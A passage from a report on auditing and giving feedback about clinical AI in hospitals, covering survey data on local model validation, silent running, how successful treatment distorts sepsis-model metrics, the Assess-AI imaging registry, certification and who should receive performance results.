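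Comparison with peers can make good performers worse. A doctor who already prescribes very little may see the average and conclude that prescribing more is harmless. Schwartz and colleagues report that experts advise against using the average as the only comparison because they fear performance will drift towards it. England avoided the problem by writing only to high prescribers, and Ontario avoided it by giving the lowest-prescribing quarter's rate as a target.

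### Raising the average and narrowing the spread

All the effects described so far are changes in the average. If one hospital gives recommended care to 50% of its patients and another to 80%, and each gains 6 points, they are still 30 points apart. Feedback narrows the gap only if the lower hospital gains more, which matters to a hospital group that wants its AI systems to perform equally well at every site.

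Even the Cochrane averages imply different gains, depending on how the effect is expressed. Besides the mean gain of 6.2 points, Ivers and colleagues report that feedback multiplied the odds of desired practice by 1.47 (the odds ratio). The table applies each figure to three imaginary hospitals.

| Rate before feedback | If every hospital gains 6.2 points | If the odds rise by a factor of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
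| 20% | 26.2% | 26.9% |
| 50% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| 80% | 86.2% | 85.5% |

If every hospital gains the same number of points, the gaps stay at 30 points. If the odds ratio is the same at every hospital, the gap between the upper two shrinks to 26 points and the gap between the lower two grows to almost 33. An average effect can't show which pattern is closer to the truth, because that depends on which hospitals improved.

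The finding that gains are larger where performance starts low comes from comparing whole trials. Doctors in a trial with an average starting rate of 40% may gain more than doctors in a trial that starts at 80%, but it doesn't follow that the worst doctors within either trial gain more than their colleagues. A hospital may perform worst because it is short of staff, and the same shortage could prevent it from acting on its feedback.

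Uneven gains can even widen the spread. The general relationship is:

Variance after = variance before + variance of gains + 2 × covariance

The covariance here is between each hospital's starting rate and its gain, and it is negative when hospitals that start lower gain more. Suppose the hospitals' starting rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and their gains average 6 points with a standard deviation of 5. If the gains are unrelated to the starting rates, the standard deviation afterwards is √(100 + 25), or 11.2 points, so the hospitals are further apart even though the average has improved. To keep the standard deviation at 10 points, the correlation between starting rate and gain would have to be −0.25.

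Few feedback trials appear to have tested the effect on spread, but some publish figures that allow a rough check. In Ontario, doctors who received letters had a lower average prescribing rate than the controls (56.0 compared with 59.4 per 1,000 visits) and a smaller standard deviation (39.2 compared with 42.0). The standard deviation was about 70% of the average in both groups, as one would expect if high and low prescribers all cut back by a similar percentage. High prescribers would then have cut more prescriptions but remained just as high relative to other doctors.

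In the second Swiss trial, the middle half of doctors with feedback prescribed between 6.1 and 11.4 antibiotics per 100 consultations, compared with 6.0 to 11.8 among the controls. The range was slightly narrower with feedback, but this could be due to chance or could predate the trial.

Giving feedback only to the worst performers is a more direct way to narrow the spread. *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback?* describes a local health organisation's choice between concentrating on its poorest performers, which may close the gap, and dividing its effort among everyone, which may do more for the average.

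The narrowing can be modest, as it was with the English letters. Hallsworth and colleagues estimated that writing to all the high-prescribing practices in their trial would cut national prescribing by 0.85%. Since the letter would cut these practices' own prescribing by 3.3%, they must account for about 26% of all antibiotics prescribed, although they are only about 20% of practices. If practices are of similar size, the high prescribers prescribe about 40% more than the rest, and the letter would reduce that to about 36% more.

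Both trials also left out extreme cases. Hallsworth and colleagues excluded 79 practices with unusually high rates, in case the figures were wrong or the practices served unusual patients. Schwartz and colleagues excluded doctors above the 99th percentile because their rates were implausibly high. These were sensible precautions against misleading figures, but extreme cases add most to the spread, and some may have had real problems. The trials provide no evidence on how feedback would have affected them.

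## Surveys and programme reports on how hospitals monitor and correct AI

Giving a hospital feedback on its AI requires measuring how the system performs there. American hospitals increasingly do this themselves, but many check only some of their models, and independent hospitals check the least.

### How many hospitals check their models

In *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) estimated from a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, such as more false alarms for one ethnic group than another. Checking was more common at hospitals that built their own models,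 according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The researchers attributed this to the similar skills needed to build a model and to check one.

The 61% appears to leave out hospitals that had checked only some of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used the same survey and found that 63% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy and another 17% had checked some or a few. The share that had checked most or all of them for accuracy rose to 71% in 2024, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The 2024 survey also asked about monitoring after installation, which 58% of hospitals did for most or all of their models.

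These figures come from hospitals' own answers, and only about half of hospitals replied. A hospital that calculated one AUROC before installation could give the same answer about accuracy as one that recalculates it every quarter. For accuracy, 82% of respondents said their hospital had checked at least a few models and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% who said it had checked none. The survey is meant for whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, any test results may not be reaching the people who could act on them.

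The table gives the share of hospitals with predictive AI that had done each check for most or all of their models in 2024.

| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned hospitals | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit hospitals | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Very small, remote hospitals | 59% | 47% | 47% |
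| Customers of the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals also fell further behind. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that checked accuracy dropped from 44% to 41%, while among system hospitals it rose from 66% to 76%. Even so, system hospitals were more likely to have AI that they didn't fully monitor, because 86% of them used predictive AI and only 37% of independent hospitals did. Multiplying these figures by the shares that did not monitor most of their models gives about 33% of all system hospitals and 23% of all independent ones.

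Hospitals now have more AI to check. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, most often to write notes from recordings of consultations. About half of the hospitals with AI said they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by rewriting the prompts. If so, these adaptations are a new reason why the same product can behave differently in two hospitals. The study did not report how many hospitals check these systems.

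### Local validation and silent running

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, agree with Van Calster and colleagues that tests at a few other sites can't settle whether a model will work everywhere. They want each hospital to test the model on its own patients and repeat the test regularly, in four steps:

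1. Run the model on the hospital's past records.
2. Connect it to live data and record its scores without showing them to staff, then compare the scores with what happened to the patients. This is silent running.
3. Fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period.
4. Switch on the output for staff, and keep repeating the test.

Silent running can reveal faults that do not show up in tests on past records. An old record already contains the blood result, whereas the live model may have to produce a score before the laboratory has released it. Silent running also keeps alerts from influencing the outcome label, but it does not show how staff will respond to them. The third step also poses a problem, because a hospital that fine-tunes a model on the silent data needs fresh data to test it.

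A longer silent period gives more precise results, but if the model works, patients go without its help in the meantime. With 50 cases of sepsis and a measured sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and with 200 cases it is about 6. The American College of Radiology (2025) says that some institutions introduce a system in stages, starting with cases whose answers they know, then running a limited trial in the clinic, and then releasing it to everyone. The whole process takes them three to six months.

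Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's sepsis model silently, without showing staff the alerts, at their four health systems, but could not because patient care relied on the alerts. The sites instead switched to version 2 and kept version 1 scoring in the background. At its next update, a hospital could do the reverse and run the new version silently while the old one continued to alert staff. Both versions would then score the same patients, although the old version's alerts could still influence who met the definition of sepsis.

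How often to repeat the test depends on how quickly a system's performance changes. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, suggests testing often at first, then less often if the system proves stable. The American College of Radiology also suggests retesting after a change of scanner, imaging protocol or patient population, for instance when a hospital opens a new clinic. Such changes can worsen performance suddenly, so scheduled tests alone may not be enough.

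Some outcomes also take a long time to observe. A hospital that monitors predictions of 30-day survival won't notice a fault for at least a month. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes checking how well the model predicts survival to five days as an early warning, but this check could miss errors in predicting later deaths.

### How successful treatment distorts monitoring

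Once alerts are in use, the cases they prevent count as false alarms, so a good system can appear to be failing. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published model. They assumed that doctors treated some flagged patients who would otherwise have gone untreated, and that the treatment sometimes worked. As treatment became more frequent and effective, the measured AUROC fell sharply, although the model's ability to predict had not changed. A hospital that judged the model by its measured AUROC alone might abandon a useful tool.

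Ansari and colleagues review several ways around this problem, each with a drawback. Withholding alerts from random patients gives a clean test but is harder to justify once the alerts are part of normal care. Tracking patients' outcomes avoids the labelling problem, but outcomes can fail to improve because staff distrust a good model, or improve because of the season. Adding treatment to the model as a predictor can make matters worse, because doctors treat the sickest patients and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk.

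Monitoring only untreated patients is simpler, but Feng (2022) warns that it can falsely suggest that a model has deteriorated. These patients are mostly those the model rated low-risk, and the mix changes as doctors trust the model more.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the alerts prevented and adding them back. In terms of patient counts, their formulas are:

True PPV = observed PPV + prevented cases / alerts

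True sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (observed cases + prevented cases)

In the example of 1,000 patients from the start of the report, the model flags 260, including 80 of the 100 who would develop sepsis. If treatment after an alert prevents 30 of those 80 cases, the record shows only 50 flagged cases and 20 missed ones. Sensitivity then appears to be 50 / 70, or 71%, and PPV appears to be 50 / 260, or 19%. Adding back the 30 prevented cases gives the true figures of 80% and 31%.

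The hospital can't count prevented cases directly, so it has to estimate them from the effect of the treatment. If treatment lowers a patient's risk of sepsis by 20 percentage points, and the share of patients who receive it rises from 10% to 25% after the alerts begin, the estimate is:

Prevented cases = 1,000 × (0.20 × 0.25 − 0.20 × 0.10) = 30

The result is accurate only if the effect of treatment is really 20 points. If the hospital wrongly estimated the effect at 10 points, it would add back 15 cases and calculate a sensitivity of 76% and a PPV of 25%. The effect is hard to measure from ordinary records because doctors choose whom to treat, and no test can rule out unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients.

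In simulations, the method's estimates were close to the true figures. It applies only to systems that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence staff only through alerts, so it would need further development before a hospital could use it for Epic's sepsis model, which rescores patients throughout a stay. Under these assumptions, the share of unflagged patients who stay free of the condition needs no correction. It is 720 of 740 with or without the prevented cases, because the alerts don't affect those patients.

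### A registry that compares sites

The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares imaging AI across hospitals. It covers uses such as detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and neck fractures. Participating sites submit the AI's results, the radiologist's report, the patient's demographic details and technical information about the scan, according to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*. A language model reads each report and extracts the finding, for example whether the radiologist saw a bleed. The registry then calculates concordance, the share of scans on which the AI and the report agree.

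Each site receives its results and can compare them with national figures and with those of similar facilities, matched on features such as region and urban or rural location. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, describe a tool that lets local staff open a scan on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed and look for the reason. They suggest that hospitals review concordance monthly and set a threshold for investigating.

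The number of hospitals taking part is less clear. *Assess-AI* (Bizzo, 2024) described a pilot with 15 sites and two uses of AI. By December 2025, 2,321 facilities were using the software that sends data to the registry, but that software also serves the College's other programmes, so the figure doesn't show how many had joined this one. Fees run from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, and new organisations pay another $500 to register. A small hospital could probably pay these fees more easily than it could spare staff to investigate the results.

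Concordance is a weak measure of performance when the condition is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the AI catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 48 other scans. If the radiologists' reports are all correct, the AI's results differ from theirs on 53 scans, a concordance of 94.7%. A system that never flagged anything would differ on only 50 scans and score 95%. Sites therefore need to measure missed bleeds and false alarms separately. The College's advice to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends tracking missed urgent findings.

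The radiologist's report is also an imperfect standard. If the AI spots a small bleed that the radiologist overlooks, the registry counts an error by the AI. If the radiologist saw the AI's output first and deferred to it, both may be wrong and still agree. Radiologists who defer more would make their hospital's AI look more accurate. The College calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because the language model can also misread a report.

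Coombs and colleagues, two of whom work for the College, give examples of how a site might use the registry. If concordance falls after a scanner's software upgrade, staff can filter the results by scanner and software version and take the problem to the vendor. If PPV is lower than in the studies that supported the product's approval, the condition may simply be rarer locally. These examples show how the comparison is meant to work, but they are not evidence that AI improves at participating hospitals.

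### Certification and regulation

American hospitals have plenty of guidance on monitoring AI, most of it voluntary. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI. Its standards cover governance, data management, bias, monitoring of safety and performance, and staff training. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the certification is in line with guidance from the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group.

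The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine approved a joint standard for imaging AI in 2026. It advises practices to keep a list of their AI tools and versions, test each tool locally before use, monitor it afterwards, and decide in advance what would make them stop using it. The College also recognises centres that attest to taking these steps. This recognition shows that a hospital has a process, but not that its AI works well, since even a diligent committee can miss a badly mapped data field.

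Many AI devices on the American market have had mainly retrospective or fixed tests, according to Medical Device Network. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after release. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use.

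In their replies, hospitals and professional bodies disagree somewhat about who should be responsible for monitoring. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address hospitals' lack of resources, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The American College of Radiology wanted participation in registries such as its own to count towards manufacturers' monitoring duties. That could bring in more sites, though the College would benefit. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, urge policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. Such a requirement would help independent hospitals most, since they are the least likely to monitor AI themselves.

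The European Union's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use, but in July 2026 legislators postponed the Act's duties for such systems.

### Who should receive the results

Applying the lessons of the audit and feedback trials to AI is an inference. The inference depends on who receives the results, because only people can change a model's settings or how staff work with it.

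In the trials, feedback worked better when it compared people with top performers. For a hospital's AI team, a useful target would be the best result among hospitals with similar patients, or the result other copies of its model achieve on the same test cases. A specialist hospital given the country's highest AUROC as its target might spend months trying to fix a model that was already performing as well as it could on that hospital's patients. Vendors could receive the same comparison across all their customers, and may be the only ones able to see that every poor result comes from one software version.

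Clinicians need a different measure, such as how quickly each ward treated patients who had both an alert and sepsis, shown alongside the results of the best wards. This is fairer than counting the alerts each doctor acted on, because many alerts are false. In the trials, feedback on individual results was also more effective than feedback on team results. For software, the equivalent is a separate figure for each instance and version, since an average across a hospital chain can hide one broken copy.

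A respected local champion and a discussion of the results could help persuade clinicians to change how they respond to alerts. Practical help matters more than persuasion when an engineer only has to reconnect a laboratory feed, especially at an independent hospital without an AI team. An action plan should name the setting to change, the person who will change it, and the test of whether the change worked. The American College of Radiology advises hospitals to tell the vendor, confirm the cause, suspend the system if patients are at risk, and monitor it for a while after the repair.

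Chang and colleagues report that 74% of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating models. Hospitals most often named a special AI committee (66%) and least often named IT staff (41%). Involving several groups can add expertise, but each group may assume that another is dealing with a poor result. If IT staff never see the evaluation, a data fault may go unrepaired.

Sending results to the wrong people can waste most of the possible gain. Suppose an unmapped field has cut a sepsis model's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, and staff act on 70% of correct alerts. Of 100 patients with sepsis, 42 get a response to an alert. Feedback that raised the staff's response rate by 6 points, about the average gain in the Cochrane review, would bring this to about 46, while repairing the field would bring it to 56. At another hospital, the model might catch 80% of cases while staff act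 on only 30% of correct alerts, so 24 patients get a response. Even a model that caught every case would raise that to only 30, so this hospital should work on the response first.

The table matches common causes of differences between hospitals with remedies and the people who could apply them. The matches are inferences from the evidence on how AI systems differ, and no trial has tested the table as a whole.

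| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable threshold | Sensitivity is low and specificity high, or the reverse, with a normal AUROC | Choose a new threshold from local scores | AI committee, with the vendor if it controls the setting |
| Unmapped or broken data field | An input is missing or never changes | Repair the connection and rerun old records | IT staff or vendor |
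| Outdated version | Two versions give different results on the same cases | Update, then test again | Vendor and IT staff |
| New scanner or scanner software | Scores shift on the date of the change | Set a separate threshold or change how staff take images | Imaging staff and vendor |
| Poor local fine-tuning | The supplied model does better on new local patients than the tuned one | Retrain on better records or return to the supplied model | Vendor or in-house data scientists |
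| Late blood tests | Many patients develop sepsis before they have a reliable score | Take and process blood sooner | Emergency department and laboratory managers |
| Slow response to alerts | The model performs well but treatment is late | Give feedback, or send alerts to someone else | Clinicians and their managers |
| Patients who are hard to assess | The AUROC matches the one expected for these patients | Find a model with better inputs, or do without one | AI committee |
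| A different definition of the outcome | The difference disappears under a common definition | Correct the report and leave the software alone | Analysts |

The AI team can't fix some problems, such as late blood tests. Changing the threshold would not help the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that had no reliable score in time.

The best evidence that hospitals act on test results for their software comes from the Leapfrog test of prescribing systems, where worse public ratings seem to have prompted larger improvements. But hospitals control many of the settings in prescribing software. If the vendor controls an AI model's threshold, a public rating might embarrass the hospital without giving it any way to improve.

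Repeated reports can remind doctors who may drift back to old habits, but they have a different purpose for AI. A corrected threshold stays the same until someone changes it, though an update or a new machine can make it wrong. Coombs and colleagues expect monitoring to take the most staff time when a system is first installed and when scanners or versions change, which suggests that reports should be frequent then and could be rarer in between.

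### Keeping useful local differences

AI could perform worse if managers respond to a comparison between hospitals by bringing every site towards the average. In the four-site study of Epic's model, the thresholds that gave 60% sensitivity averaged about 29. If all four sites had adopted 29, only Oregon would have kept its sensitivity at 60%. Michigan would have missed more cases, and the other two sites would have had more false alarms.

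Youssef and colleagues argue that some models shouldn't work equally well everywhere. For example, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital relies partly on how the hospital organises care. If such a model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how.

Local adaptation can also hide poor care. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe* (2023), an article on prediction models for cancer, warns that fitting a model to one institution's outcomes can build existing inequalities into its predictions. If a national model predicts that 10% of a hospital's patients will die and 15% do, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.5, which should prompt questions. If the hospital then recalibrates the model to its own results, it will predict 15% and the ratio will fall to 1, even though just as many patients die. The recalibrated predictions may be more accurate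 for the next patient, but the hospital should still judge its care against the national model's predictions.

A hospital could test whether a locally fine-tuned version is worth keeping by comparing it with the standard version on recent local patients whose records were not used in the fine-tuning. If the local version catches more cases for the same number of false alarms, the hospital has good reason to keep it, even if it differs greatly from the versions other hospitals use. If it does no better, the hospital has reason to prefer the standard version, which is easier to maintain. Thresholds need a separate decision because they are partly a matter of preference. Whoever sets them should write down the reason, so that others can tell whether an unusual alert rate is intended.
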